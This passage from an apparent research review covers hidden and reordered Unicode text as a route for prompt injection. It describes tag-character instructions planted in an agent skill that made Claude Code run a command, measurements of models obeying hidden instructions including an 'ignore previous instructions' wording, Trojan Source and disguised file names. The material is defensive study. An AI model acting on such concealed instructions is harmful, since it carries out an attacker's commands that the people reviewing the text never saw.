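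The override draws nothing itself, but it failed the screening because it changes how neighbouring characters are displayed. The left-to-right override passed at first, presumably because it changes nothing in text that already runs left to right. Li and colleagues point out that it can affect the display elsewhere, and they do not claim that any of their characters is invisible in every program. Their screening tested only whether the display changed, not whether a reader would notice the change or could still read the text.

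The two families of invisible characters that matter most for hidden instructions are zero-width characters and tag characters. Zero-width characters have everyday uses, such as keeping two letters from joining or combining several emoji into one. Tag characters are a block of invisible code points, one for each ASCII letter, digit and punctuation mark. Unicode introduced them to label the language of a text, then deprecated that use, and later reused some of them in certain emoji.

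Language Log's file has two brackets with twelve tag characters between them that spell "Language Log". A browser that handles tag characters as Unicode intends shows the brackets with nothing in between. Rearranging ordinary letters could not produce that result. Mark Liberman suggested in the comments that it would be better if programs showed tag characters as gibberish, so that readers would at least know something was there.

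Invisible characters can also survive transmission. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters for text messages, tested messages containing invisible characters and look-alike letters over SMS and its successor, RCS. The characters arrived intact, and the messages looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

Tag characters became known as a channel for prompt injection in January 2024. Riley Goodside posted a demonstration in which a person pasted harmless-looking text into ChatGPT and the chatbot generated a picture, because the text also contained an instruction in tag characters. Security researcher Johann Rehberger described the discovery on 14 January in *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. The post introduced a tool for writing and revealing such text. According to Rehberger, models had learned to read tag characters because their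 training data apparently contained them. Rehberger also warned that human approval is a weak safeguard, because whoever copies, forwards or approves the text delivers the hidden instruction with it.

Two years later, Rehberger applied the method to agent skills, which are folders of written instructions that an AI agent loads when a task requires them. People download skills from public collections, and a cautious user might well read one before using it. In *Scary Agent Skills*, a February 2026 post on Embrace The Red, Rehberger added an instruction in tag characters to a genuine skill about security practices from OpenAI's collection. The file looked unchanged, but when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used the skill, it printed the phrase specified in the hidden text and ran a command.

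One researcher ran this demonstration with automatic approval of commands switched on, and it does not show how often the method works. When Rehberger repeated it on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible characters and refused, but a check at about the same time found no such protection for skills on the claude.ai website. A scan of OpenAI's collection and the public collection for OpenClaw, another agent, found some invisible characters. Nearly all belonged to emoji or to test files for security scanners, and none spelled out an instruction.

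### Whether models can read invisible instructions

A person cannot see an invisible instruction, and a model may not be able to decode it either. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, measured how often models can. A CAPTCHA is a test that people pass and programs fail, and this test is meant to be the reverse. Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and hid in each a short instruction to give a particular wrong answer. A model counted as following the instruction if it gave only that answer.

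The experiment encoded the instruction in two ways. The tag version replaced each character with one invisible tag character. The zero-width version replaced each character with eight invisible characters, using two kinds of zero-width character for the ones and zeros of binary code. "Reply VIOLET" therefore took 12 invisible characters in the tag version and 96 in the zero-width version.

Graves also varied how much help the models had. In the first condition, they received no hint. In the second, they were told in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that certain characters carried a hidden message. In the third, they received the full rules for decoding it. The fourth combined the full rules with more aggressive wording that told the model to ignore its previous instructions. Graves tested each of the five models in every condition, with and without a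 tool for running Python code, which produced 8,308 graded answers.

| Model | Followed the hidden instruction, no code tool | With code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made a large difference because a model could write a small program to decode the characters, which is much easier than decoding them from the tokens. But three of the four conditions behind these averages included a hint. Without a hint or the tool, no model followed the hidden instruction in more than 1.1% of cases. With the tool but no hint, the rates ranged from 0% to 11%. With both, the most susceptible combinations reached 98% to 100%.

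The models also differed in which invisible characters they could read. Given the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none of those written in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed all the tag instructions and between 48% and 68% of the zero-width ones. Graves suspects the cause is a difference in tokenisers or training data, but did not examine either. The aggressive wording had no consistent effect. Across both tool conditions, it lowered the rate for Opus from 32.0% to 23.9% and raised it for Sonnet from 43.7% to 59.6%.

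The rates without hints are the relevant ones for a web page or a CV sent to a recruiter, because someone who controls only the document cannot write in the system prompt. A visible note explaining how to decode the hidden characters would alert the reviewer. Graves therefore treats the results with hints as a measure of what models can do when prompted. The hidden instructions were also harmless, and stronger models than the five tested have since appeared. These may be better at both decoding such text and refusing to act on it.

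Differences between the tests may explain why Rehberger succeeded with Claude Code while the rates without hints were low. An agent loads a skill to follow it, whereas the trivia questions gave the models no reason to look for further instructions. Rehberger was also trying to produce a working demonstration, and mentions that placing the instructions in several parts of the skill makes the demonstration more reliable.

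Graves did not test direction controls, and the results do not carry over to them. An invisible instruction usually fails because the model cannot decode it. A reordered instruction with fluent stored text needs no decoding, since the model receives ordinary letters in their ordinary order. It is more likely to fail because a person can see on the screen that something is wrong.

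## File names and source code that display in a misleading order

People used direction controls to deceive others well before anyone tried them on language models. Criminals and spies have used them since at least 2010 to pass off malicious files as documents or pictures, and in 2021 two researchers at Cambridge showed that the same characters could disguise what a program does. In both cases, the machine processed the characters in their stored order while a person relied on the order shown on screen. These are the nearest precedents for hiding an instruction to a model from a human reviewer.

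### Programs that look like pictures

Windows uses a file's extension, the letters after the last dot in its name, to determine how to open it. It opens a .jpg file as a picture and runs an .exe file as a program, so people learn to check the extension before they double-click. A right-to-left override can make the displayed name end in different letters, but the stored extension stays the same, so Windows still runs the program.

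The earliest malicious use in The Georgia Straight's *Homeless in Vancouver*, a newspaper piece on the history of the trick, is a 2010 email campaign that disguised a program as a text file. Citizen Lab's *From Bahrain With Love* (2012) analyses a more targeted case. In April and May 2012, someone emailed spyware to Bahraini pro-democracy activists, in at least one message under the name of an Al Jazeera correspondent. One of the files was a program with this name:

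```
Stored:     [RLO]gpj.1bajaR.exe
Displayed:  exe.Rajab1.jpg
```

The file had the usual Windows icon for a picture, and opening it displayed a picture. It also installed software that collected screenshots, keystrokes, passwords and recordings of Skype calls.

The real extension is still visible at the left end of the name, and it reads correctly because "exe" is the same backwards. Recipients could easily overlook it, since file names often contain odd fragments and only the last few letters seem to matter.

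Whether the trick worked also depended on the software. *edocinU edirrevO tfeL ot thgiR gnisU erawlaM* (Sean, 2011), a post for the security company F-Secure, examines a file from a surge of such spam in August 2011. Windows displayed the file's ending as .exe while it was inside a zip archive and as .doc after extraction. Krebs on Security (2011), the blog of the journalist Brian Krebs, describes an attempt to attach a disguised program to a Gmail message. Gmail recognised the program and blocked it, but the warning included the file's name, so the override made part of the warning display backwards.

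Attackers have continued to use this method. They used it in Telegram's Windows app from March 2017, according to Securelist's *Zero-day vulnerability in Telegram*, a report from the security company Kaspersky. They sent scripts that the app displayed as PNG images, and used them to install cryptocurrency miners and remote-control software. Telegram has since fixed the flaw. Krebs on Security (2023) describes a phishing file that a reader received that year. Windows displayed the file as a PDF, and Microsoft's email filter had let it through. MITRE ATT&CK's *Masquerading* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists five hacking groups that have disguised files with overrides. MITRE last revised the entry in May 2026.

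None of these reports gives the number of recipients who fell for the disguise or the number who noticed it. The disguise probably works sometimes, since attackers have kept using it for more than a decade. But adding one character to a file name takes almost no effort, so even a low success rate would explain why they bother.

### How source code can mislead a reviewer

Trojan Source applied the idea to whole programs. It came out on 1 November 2021 and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2023. Boucher and Anderson wrote in their announcement that the paper grew out of the research on language software in *Bad Characters*.

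A compiler reads source code, the text that programmers write, in stored order and translates it into instructions for the machine. Most programming languages reject stray control characters except in comments and strings. Comments are notes for human readers, which the compiler skips. Strings are pieces of text, such as a message to the user, that the program handles as data. It is useful to allow almost any character in both, since a programmer may want to write comments in Hebrew or display a message in Arabic.

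The bidirectional algorithm does not account for where a comment or string ends. If a comment opens a direction control without closing it, the control affects the rest of the line and can change where the code that follows is displayed. The reviewer then sees the boundary between comment and code in the wrong place.

A random rearrangement would produce nonsense on the screen. Boucher and Anderson found that they could choose the rearrangement so that the displayed line was also valid code. They describe three classes of deception:

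| Class | What the reviewer sees | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| Early return | The word "return" as part of a comment | Leaves the function at that point and skips the rest of it |
| Commenting-out | A condition that the program seems to check | Ignores the condition, which is really inside a comment |
| Stretched string | A short string followed by a comment | Treats the apparent comment as part of the string, so a comparison with the short string fails |

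In the paper's example of an early return, a program appears to subtract 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100, but the balance stays at 100. In the examples of the other two classes, the program displays "You are an admin" to someone who is not an admin, although the code on the screen seems to prevent this.

These programs depend on the strict grammar of code, in which a single mark can change more than most marks in ordinary prose can. The position of the two-character mark that closes a comment can decide whether a whole line runs, so a small change in displayed order can hide a large change in behaviour.

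Boucher and Anderson made working examples in 12 languages: C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, Assembly and Solidity. Commenting-out worked in all 12 without making the code look unusual. Early returns looked natural only in Python, SQL, Assembly and Solidity, because in the others the marks around the comment appeared in an unusual form. Only the compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts, already had a partial defence. It rejected overrides and directional embeddings but accepted isolates, which were enough for the attack.

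Whether a reviewer saw the misleading order also depended on their software. In tests in October 2021, Visual Studio Code displayed the misleading order, as did GitHub's website in Chrome, Firefox and Edge. Sublime Text ignored the controls and IntelliJ displayed them as visible symbols, so neither hid the change. Many editors also show comments in a different colour from code, which might give the deception away. Boucher and Anderson got mixed results from this and expected most developers not to notice odd colours. However, one commenter on Krebs on Security (2021), who already knew what to look for, said the colours in Visual Studio Code made the examples obvious.

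### The disclosure and the search for attacks

Boucher and Anderson began warning software suppliers on 25 July 2021 and gave them 99 days to prepare before publication. All 19 companies and organisations they contacted confirmed receiving the report, and nine eventually committed to a patch. Eleven ran programmes that pay people for reporting vulnerabilities, and five of those paid an average of $2,246.

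Suppliers tended to close the report at once if it didn't resemble a type of flaw they knew. Reports that named the supplier's own products got further. Official vulnerability numbers also helped, but the affected supplier normally requests them, so Boucher and Anderson had to ask MITRE, the issuer of last resort. On 18 October MITRE issued two, one for reordering and one for look-alike letters, both against the Unicode specification rather than any one product.

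Opinions differed on which tools should detect misleading source code. Some developers said that checking for suspicious patterns was a job for tools other than the compiler. Java's maintainers took a similar view and left it to code editors, while several other projects added warnings. Boucher and Anderson preferred to fix compilers because that would protect the most people.

GitHub searched more than a billion public commits (recorded changes to code) from January to mid-October 2021 to see whether anyone had already used the technique. The search looked for unclosed direction controls in comments and strings. It found 7,444 commits, but 98.8% of the results were false positives, such as badly formed strings in languages written from right to left. The rest included JavaScript deliberately made hard to read, programs for disguising file names, and a test case in a security scanner. In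 two cases, recipients of the confidential warning had experimented with the technique in public before the embargo ended. Volunteers from the Rust project searched Rust's public package collection and found no attacks.

At the time of publication, the method worked in every programming language tested, but there was little sign that anyone was using it. Nicholas Weaver, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Krebs on Security that the technique has "a very easy signature to scan for". That may have deterred attackers, since a direction control found in an English-language program is hard to explain away, though it would be unremarkable in an Arabic document.

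### A compiler and a language model as readers

Language models, like compilers, work from the stored characters, but they also read the comments that compilers skip. A coding agent that opens a file may therefore act on an instruction in a comment, even though the instruction has no effect on the compiled program.

As one defence for compilers, Boucher and Anderson suggest that languages could allow direction controls in comments and strings as long as each one is closed before the comment or string ends. The controls then can't disturb the code outside. This defence is weaker when a language model reads the code, because the controls can still rearrange the words of the comment itself, which doesn't matter to a compiler but may matter a good deal to a model.

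In a Trojan Source attack, the stored text has to compile and the displayed text has to look like sensible code. An attacker targeting a language model has more freedom with the stored text, because a model doesn't stop at a syntax error and can often make sense of a line with stray words and punctuation. The displayed text still has to look acceptable to a reviewer.

Models are also less predictable than compiled programs. A compiled program follows its stored logic every time it runs, but the models Khodayari and colleagues tested seldom followed injected instructions. An attacker who gets a disguised program past the reviewer has succeeded, but a disguised instruction can still fail after review because the model may not follow it.

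Using a model as a reviewer might even help the defender. A compiler accepts a valid program that returns early unless someone has added a special check. A model receives the return statement outside the comment, so it could report a fault that a human reviewer cannot see on the screen. This would work only if the model received the stored text, because a screenshot would show the same misleading order. Removing the direction controls beforehand does no harm here.

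The model also has to work out what the code does instead of assuming that it does what similar code usually does. The closest thing to a published test is Devansh's *Trojan War against State-of-the-Art LLMs*, an undated post that seems to be from about early 2025, judging by the models it tested. Devansh gave more than ten chat models the early-return program about Alice's bank balance and asked what it would output. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had all answered correctly for an ordinary version of the program, but only Grok 2 got the reordered version right. The others, including ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and GitHub Copilot, predicted that the money would leave the account.

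It is hard to tell how much of this the direction controls caused. Devansh used a single program, told the models to give no explanation, and did not check what reached them after pasting. The program's wording is also misleading, because the function is named for subtracting funds and the line that prints the final balance describes 50 as gone. A model could get the answer wrong by trusting those words, even if the controls had no effect. *CodeCrash*, a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues, found that misleading comments and names in code lowered models' performance on reasoning about programs by 23.2% on average. Models could also have missed the early return because of a related weakness described in *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2026), in which they recognise a familiar pattern in code and overlook a small bug that changes what it does.

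A fairer test would give models the same stored program with and without the controls and ask for a full review. No such experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have been published. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* tested GPT models differently, storing the code backwards so that it displayed correctly, which puts the model at a disadvantage. Current models are also far better at programming than those in Devansh's test, so they may well do better on the same program.

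*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested whether comments in code can make a reviewing model miss a vulnerability. The study added various kinds of comments to 100 code samples, each with one known vulnerability. Some claimed that a security team had already approved the code. Across eight models, these comments changed the detection rate by between −5% and +4%, with no statistically significant effect for any model. Without comments, the five commercial models found 89% to 96% of the vulnerabilities, and the three open-source models found 53% to 72%.

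The comments in this experiment were plainly visible, and Thornton wrote them once without adapting them to any model, so a persistent attacker might do better. Models can probably also resist misleading comments more easily when reviewing code than when writing it. Thornton cites an earlier study, HACKODE, in which comments led models to produce vulnerable code about 76% of the time. Thornton suggests that comments directly influence the code a model writes, whereas a model reviewing code has the faulty code in its input.

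Thornton also tried removing the comments before the review, so that the model read the code more as a compiler does. A tool that strips comments according to the language's own rules would expose a disguised early return. But in Thornton's tests, removing comments made the weaker models worse at finding vulnerabilities, because they lost helpful context along with the misleading claims.

A model that finds the fault still has to explain it to a reviewer whose screen shows the code in a misleading order. If its report quotes the line with the direction controls intact, the quotation may display in the same order, much as Gmail's warning did. The reviewer would then see a complaint about a return statement next to a line where "return" clearly appears to be part of a comment, and might reasonably conclude that the model was wrong.

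## What reaches the model: tokenisers, text extraction and screenshots

A disguise made with direction controls works only if the model receives the text in stored order. It usually does, but several programs may handle a file first. Some remove the controls, some pass them on, and a screenshot program captures the text in display order. For example, *Bad Characters* describes an account number stored as 4321 after a right-to-left override and displayed as 1234. A model would receive 4321 from the stored text but 1234 from a screenshot.

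### The account number in bytes

```
Bytes:       E2 80 AE   34  33  32  31
Characters:  [RLO]      4   3   2   1
On screen:              1   2   3   4
```

The file contains seven bytes. The first three encode the override character, which is invisible. The other four encode the digits, which appear on screen in reverse order.

The file does not contain the number 1234, which appears only when a program applies the bidirectional algorithm to work out the display order. Tokenisers don't do this, so a model can receive 1234 only if another program has done it first. Tokenisers differ, however, in whether they keep the three bytes of the override character.

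### Byte-level tokenisers

Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, divide popular models into two groups by their tokenisers. The larger group uses byte-level tokenisers, which start with the 256 possible byte values and add tokens for longer sequences. It includes Qwen, Llama 3, OLMo and OpenAI's models since GPT-2. The list does not include Claude or Gemini.

A byte-level vocabulary can represent any text, since every file consists of bytes. According to the page for *tiktoken*, OpenAI's tokeniser library, the tokens can also be converted back into the exact original text, so they must encode the override character.

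The override character may not be a single token, because token boundaries need not match character boundaries. Firestone and colleagues show how a tokeniser might split the mathematical symbol ∀, whose bytes are E2 88 80, by putting the first two bytes in one token and the third in another. The override could split in the same way. Its first two bytes, E2 80, also begin the curly quotation marks and the long dashes, which are common enough on the web for that pair of bytes to get its own token.

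Developers can see the override if they print the tokens. Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, documentation for a widely used tokeniser library, describes a step that gives each byte value its own visible character. In this notation, the override appears as âĢ®, followed by the digits in stored order.

A model may receive digits in groups. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) documents how 14 tokenisers work. Those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 first split long numbers into groups of three digits, so 4321 becomes 432 and 1, while those of Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 separate every digit. With three-digit groups, the displayed number, 1234, would become 123 and 4, so a model cannot get from one number to the other just by reading its tokens in reverse. It would need to know which digits each token contains.

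A control can also change the tokens of the words next to it. Many tokenisers have one token for a word with a space before it and another for the same word without the space. If an override comes between the space and the word, the model may receive the less familiar version, without the space. An override inside a word splits it, because these tokenisers treat a change from letters to other characters as a boundary.

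When a model quotes a file, the same bytes can return to the user. A program that displays an answer as the model writes it must convert tokens into characters as they arrive. Firestone and colleagues describe how several programs for running models, including vLLM and SGLang, once converted each token separately. If a character was split over two tokens, the user saw replacement symbols, usually a question mark in a black diamond. A quoted account number with a split override before it might therefore have appeared as replacement symbols followed by 4321, the number as stored. The programs now wait until a character is complete, which is better for almost everyone but also restores the override, so the quoted number displays as 1234 again.

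### What Unicode normalisation does

Some tokenisers normalise text before splitting it into tokens. Normalisation gives a single form to characters that Unicode defines as equivalent. For example, é can be one code point or an e followed by a combining accent, and a search for one should find the other.

The Unicode Consortium defines four normalisation forms. NFD splits characters into their parts, and NFC splits them and then recombines the parts. NFKD and NFKC do the same but also replace compatibility characters, so the single character ﬁ becomes the letters f and i.

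All four Unicode normalisation forms leave all twelve direction controls in place, because normalisation replaces a character only if Unicode has given it a decomposition, and no direction control has one. Normalisation can reorder accents on the same letter, but it never moves one letter past another.

A related operation, NFKC_Casefold, does remove all twelve direction controls, because it deletes the characters that Unicode marks as safe to ignore. Unicode provides it for comparing names and other identifiers. It also removes differences between upper and lower case, which makes it a poor choice for text that a model has to read closely. It is easily confused with nfkc_cf, a setting in the tokeniser library SentencePiece. According to SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule*, that setting adds case folding to NFKC. Case folding mostly converts text to lower case and doesn't by itself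 delete invisible characters.

Ten of the 14 tokenisers that Altıntaş and colleagues studied apply no Unicode normalisation. Qwen 3 and Aya use NFC, TokenMonster uses NFD and XGLM uses NFKC. NFKC helps a good deal with decorative letters. When a benchmark replaced ordinary characters with styled ones, the 14 models lost an average of 53% of the accuracy they had on the original questions, while XGLM lost only 11%. But NFKC has no effect on bidirectional override characters, so it doesn't protect a model from unusual Unicode text in general.

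### SentencePiece and its cleaning rules

The second group that Firestone and colleagues describe uses byte fallback. These tokenisers build most of their vocabulary from whole characters and keep a separate token for each byte value, which they use to encode any character missing from the vocabulary. Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and Phi-3 work this way. The model receives the right-to-left override as one token if the vocabulary includes it, and otherwise as three, for the bytes E2, 80 and AE.

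Tokenisers without byte fallback can lose a bidirectional control character. Some replace it with a generic "unknown" token, which shows that something was there but doesn't identify it. TokenMonster ignores characters missing from its vocabulary, so a control character it lacks would not reach the model.

Many models in this group use SentencePiece, which applies a normalisation rule that the developer picks when building the tokeniser. The default, nmt_nfkc, combines NFKC with some extra treatment of spaces. The "identity" rule leaves the text unchanged. Developers can also write their own rules, including ones that delete chosen characters. SentencePiece stores the rule in the model file, so two models built with the same library can treat the same override differently. Gemma 2 and Phi-3, for instance, apply no Unicode normalisation.

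Hugging Face's library has a cleaner called Nmt, which the company describes as equivalent to SentencePiece's original preprocessing. The description mentions "removing control characters", which could mislead a reader into thinking that it removes direction overrides. In Unicode, the term properly refers to 65 codes inherited from older standards, such as the tab and the backspace, while the direction controls are classed as format characters.

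The source code for *tokenizers 0.23.1* on docs.rs shows that Nmt removes 30 of the 65 old control codes and replaces some other characters with spaces, including U+200B to U+200F, a range that contains the left-to-right and right-to-left marks. The Arabic letter mark and the directional embeddings, overrides and isolates all pass through unchanged.

Nmt removes the two less dangerous marks, which writers of Hebrew and Arabic use to keep an exclamation mark in its place, but leaves in the controls that can reverse an account number or swap two phrases. A security team would choose nearly the opposite. Its developers were presumably trying to tidy spacing and didn't consider security.

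For the same reason, a test with one invisible character is weak evidence of how another will be handled. Altıntaş and colleagues list how 14 tokenisers treat zero-width characters. Twelve keep them, while mBERT and XGLM remove or replace them. A cleaner like Nmt would pass a test with zero-width spaces because it replaces them with ordinary spaces, but it would still let a bidirectional override through.

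### BERT-style cleaning

BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, has a more thorough cleaner. Search systems and text classifiers still use models of this family. Hugging Face's version of the cleaner, in docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2*, runs by default and removes every character in Unicode's "other" categories, except tabs and line breaks, which it turns into spaces. Those categories include format characters, so it removes all twelve direction controls.

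The cleaner examines characters one at a time and keeps each one, drops it or replaces it with a space. It doesn't reorder them, so removing the override leaves the digits of the account number in the order 4, 3, 2, 1.

| Processing before the text is cut into tokens | Right-to-left override | Right-to-left mark | Account number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | kept | kept | 4321 |
| NFC, NFD, NFKC or NFKD | kept | kept | 4321 |
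| Nmt cleaning | kept | becomes a space | 4321 |
| BERT cleaning | removed | removed | 4321 |
| NFKC_Casefold | removed | removed | 4321 |

The last column never changes, because deleting an override doesn't change the stored order. To get 1234, a program would have to run the bidirectional algorithm and save the result, which none of these steps does. Cleaning a document before passing it to a model therefore keeps the stored wording but removes some of the signs that anything was odd about it.

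BERT-style cleaning works less well on text whose letters are reversed in the file but display as a normal word. With the override characters present, a model has at least a hint that it should read the letters backwards. Cleaning removes those characters, so the model receives only the reversed word.

Cleaning also creates exceptions to a claim by Firestone and colleagues that every tokeniser will give different tokens to two texts that look the same but contain different characters. The claim holds for tokenisers that keep every character. But the letters abc look the same on screen whether or not they are inside an isolate, and BERT's cleaner reduces both versions to the same text.

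Many applications use a small classifier to screen text before it reaches a large model. If the classifier is a BERT-type model and the large model uses a byte-level tokeniser, the large model receives all the control characters but the classifier receives none, so it cannot detect them. Both receive the letters in the same order. Companies that offer models over the internet may also clean text on their servers first, so a tokeniser's published code doesn't always show what the model receives.

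### Copying and pasting

Pasting a passage into a chatbot normally sends the stored characters, including any direction controls in the selection. Someone who selects only the digits of the account number may miss the override, because it takes up no space on the screen and comes before the first stored digit. The pasted number would then display as 4321.

Web pages and word processors can also set text direction without control characters, but this direction is often lost when the text is pasted as plain text. The Unicode Consortium says programs should insert equivalent direction controls in such cases, for example during cut and paste, to preserve the correct order. It acknowledges that programs do not generally support this.

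Text pasted into the chat box loses the page's special ordering. This is a nuisance for Hebrew and Arabic readers, because punctuation and brand names can jump to the wrong place. But it helps someone trying to catch a disguise, who gets a second chance to notice that the wording has changed. A program that followed the Consortium's advice would carry the misleading order over to the chat box.

### Web pages

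On web pages, the Unicode Consortium recommends HTML and CSS in place of the invisible characters. HTML marks up the parts of a page, and CSS controls their appearance. Between them, they can reproduce every kind of directional embedding, override and isolate:

| Direction control | HTML | CSS |
|---|---|---|
| Right-to-left isolate | `dir="rtl"` on any element | `direction: rtl; unicode-bidi: isolate` |
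| First strong isolate | `<bdi>` or `dir="auto"` | `unicode-bidi: plaintext` |
| Right-to-left override | `<bdo dir="rtl">`, which also isolates the text | `direction: rtl; unicode-bidi: bidi-override` |
| Right-to-left directional embedding | no equivalent | `direction: rtl; unicode-bidi: embed` |

The account number works the same way with markup:

```
In the HTML:      <bdo dir="rtl">4321</bdo>
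On screen:        1234
Extracted text:   4321
```

The page contains none of the twelve direction controls, so a search for those characters finds nothing. The model's input depends on how the software around it reads web pages. If the software passes on the raw HTML, the model gets the `bdo` tag and could in principle work out what a visitor sees. If the direction is set in CSS, the rule may be in a separate file, and the HTML shows only the name of a style, which may not reveal anything. Software that extracts plain text drops both the tags and the styles, so the model gets 4321 without any trace of the reversal.

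CSS can also rearrange whole blocks of a page, for instance by placing the third paragraph above the first. Text extractors usually follow the order of the HTML, so the extracted text can be in a different order from the displayed page. The bidirectional algorithm can cause the same kind of mismatch, but rearranging blocks with CSS has the advantage, for a deceiver, of keeping every sentence readable.

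None of this markup is suspicious in itself. Nearly every Arabic or Hebrew website sets the direction of its pages with `dir="rtl"`. Removing that setting can change how text looks to reviewers. For example, if a developer extracts the Consortium's line about the car from a right-to-left page and opens it in an ordinary log file, the line displays differently than it did for visitors to the page, although the model receives the same stored text.

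### PDF files

PDF files record the appearance of a page more than its text. They contain instructions to draw shapes at specific positions. Most also include tables that link the shapes to characters, so the text can be searched and copied, but the shapes may not be listed in reading order. An extraction program has to reconstruct the words and lines, largely from the positions of the shapes.

This causes trouble with legitimate Hebrew and Arabic documents. A program making a PDF of the words THE CAR, with the capitals again standing for right-to-left letters, may list the shapes from left to right, as RAC EHT. An extractor that copies them in that order gives the model words spelt backwards. Better extractors recognise Hebrew and Arabic letters and reverse those stretches. The text in such a PDF resembles the old mainframe data that W3C describes, which was stored in display order and unreadable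 until converted, but with PDFs the conversion may fail on individual files.

The same process can undo a disguise made with an override. The program that makes the PDF applies the override when it lays out the page, and draws the digits as 1, 2, 3, 4. An extractor that reads from left to right then returns 1234, which is what the person sees. It doesn't reverse the digits, because nothing marks them as right-to-left text.

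That outcome is likely but not certain. Some programs attach the original text to the drawn shapes so that copying and screen readers work properly. An extractor that uses the attached text may return 4321, with or without the override. Two PDFs that look identical can therefore give a model different account numbers, as can two extractors run on the same PDF. Recruiters who receive CVs as PDFs would have to test their own extractor to find out which order reaches the model.

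### Screenshots and optical character recognition

A screenshot contains no characters, only an image of the text after the override has reordered the digits, so it shows 1234. A model that accepts images receives that number, and so does a model that gets its text through optical character recognition (OCR), in which a program identifies the letters in a picture. Hidden characters such as tag characters are lost because they leave no mark on the screen. OCR can therefore serve as a countermeasure.

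A model given a screenshot sees rendered text, as a human reviewer does, but the two renderings may differ. If an AI agent's browser window is narrower than the reviewer's, lines break in different places, which can change the display order of a passage under a directional override. The agent's browser may also apply direction controls that the reviewer's editor ignores, or vice versa.

OCR adds errors of its own when it confuses similar shapes, drops spaces or merges columns. Altıntaş and colleagues grouped OCR mistakes with typing errors, look-alike letters and bad spacing in a category of textual noise. This noise lowered the accuracy of their models by 15% on average in English and 21% in the other languages. These models had only about a billion parameters, and much larger ones were more robust, but not by much. OCR software for Hebrew and Arabic also has to convert text from display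 order back to stored order, and an error there scrambles text that was correct in the file.

Agents that browse the web often receive both a screenshot and the text of the page. On a page with the reversed account number, the text contains 4321, but the screenshot shows 1234, which is also what the person who approves the payment saw. An agent asked to make the payment has to use one of the two numbers, unless it notices the difference and asks.

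### Programs that display the same text differently

The person's side of the comparison varies as well. Programs don't have to support every direction control, and they may make exceptions for structured text. Web addresses show how much this matters. In the following example from the Unicode Consortium, shortened by leaving out the opening "http", the capitals stand for Hebrew or Arabic letters:

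```
Stored:                               ab.cd.EF.GH.com/IJ/KL/mn/op
As plain text, left-to-right page:    ab.cd.HG.FE.com/LK/JI/mn/op
As plain text, right-to-left page:    mn/op/LK/JI/com.HG.FE.ab.cd
Part by part, from left to right:     ab.cd.FE.HG.com/JI/LK/mn/op
```

The name just before ".com" normally identifies the owner of a website. In the stored address, that name is GH. In the second line, the name next to ".com" is FE, which a Hebrew reader would read as EF. Someone who checks that part of an address would therefore check the wrong name. The last line follows the Consortium's recommended method, which orders the parts one by one and puts GH where people expect it. A browser might use that method in its address bar while a mail program shows the same link as plain text. The model receives the stored address whichever program the person uses.

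Older software also displays some text differently. The Unicode Consortium mentions programs that failed to keep up with changes to the algorithm and display 1/2 after an Arabic letter as 2/1. The Consortium's own online demonstration of the algorithm follows the rules from before version 6.3, which introduced isolates, so it may not show a line containing isolates as a reader would see it.

The Consortium suggests that programs can run faster if they look for right-to-left characters first and run the bidirectional algorithm only when they find some. Whether a program rearranges an English line with an override could depend on whether the programmer counted the override as a right-to-left character. A program that checked only for Hebrew and Arabic letters would show 4321.

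Terminals, the text windows in which programmers type commands, vary at least as much as the code editors that Boucher and Anderson tested. Some apply the bidirectional algorithm. Others place characters from left to right in the order they arrive, so Hebrew appears backwards and the account number appears as 4321. Many coding agents run in a terminal, so a programmer might see a file's true order there and a false one in the editor next to it. A programmer who compared the two would have a useful warning.

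### What survives a text message

Messaging adds another step, since the text passes through the sender's app, a network and the recipient's app. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* tested whether the kinds of hidden change that researchers had previously tried on spam filters survive transmission. The experimenters sent ten messages of each kind from a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra to another Samsung phone and an iPhone, over both SMS and RCS, and examined every message on arrival.

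Unlike invisible characters and look-alike letters, reorderings did not arrive intact. The sender's messaging software corrupted the right-to-left override while the message was being composed, so it never entered the network intact. The experimenters dropped reordering from the rest of the study because it was not a realistic threat under their conditions.

This result is welcome, but it covers only one sending phone and one messaging app. SMS itself does not rule out the override, because the 16-bit encoding used for Hebrew and Arabic messages can represent U+202E. The experimenters also automated sending with Selenium, a tool that controls a web browser, and the damage might have happened there rather than in the app. Companies that send texts in bulk use other software. Other messaging services have let overrides through, as Telegram's Windows app did with file names in 2017.

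Since no intact override reached either phone, the test also leaves open how their messaging apps would have displayed one.

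## What experiments and incident reports show about language models

Security writers often merge two claims about reordered text. The first is that reordering makes language software perform worse, such as by garbling a translation or causing a filter to miss an insult. The second is that reordering can make a model follow an instruction that a person reading the same text did not see. Experiments support the first claim well, at least for older systems, but nobody seems to have tested the second.

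Tests of how bidirectional control characters affect a model's performance mostly use text whose letters are stored out of order but displayed normally. An instruction hidden from a person, by contrast, has to be readable in the file. A steep fall in performance on these tests suggests that text stored out of order would be a poor way to deliver instructions, because a model can't follow an instruction it can't read.

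### Translation and classification in 2021

Boucher and colleagues ran the first large set of experiments, testing eight models on five tasks: translating sentences, detecting toxic comments, judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, labelling names in a text, and identifying the emotion in a message. Five models were open source, and three were commercial services from Google and Microsoft, including Google's Perspective, which rates the toxicity of comments.

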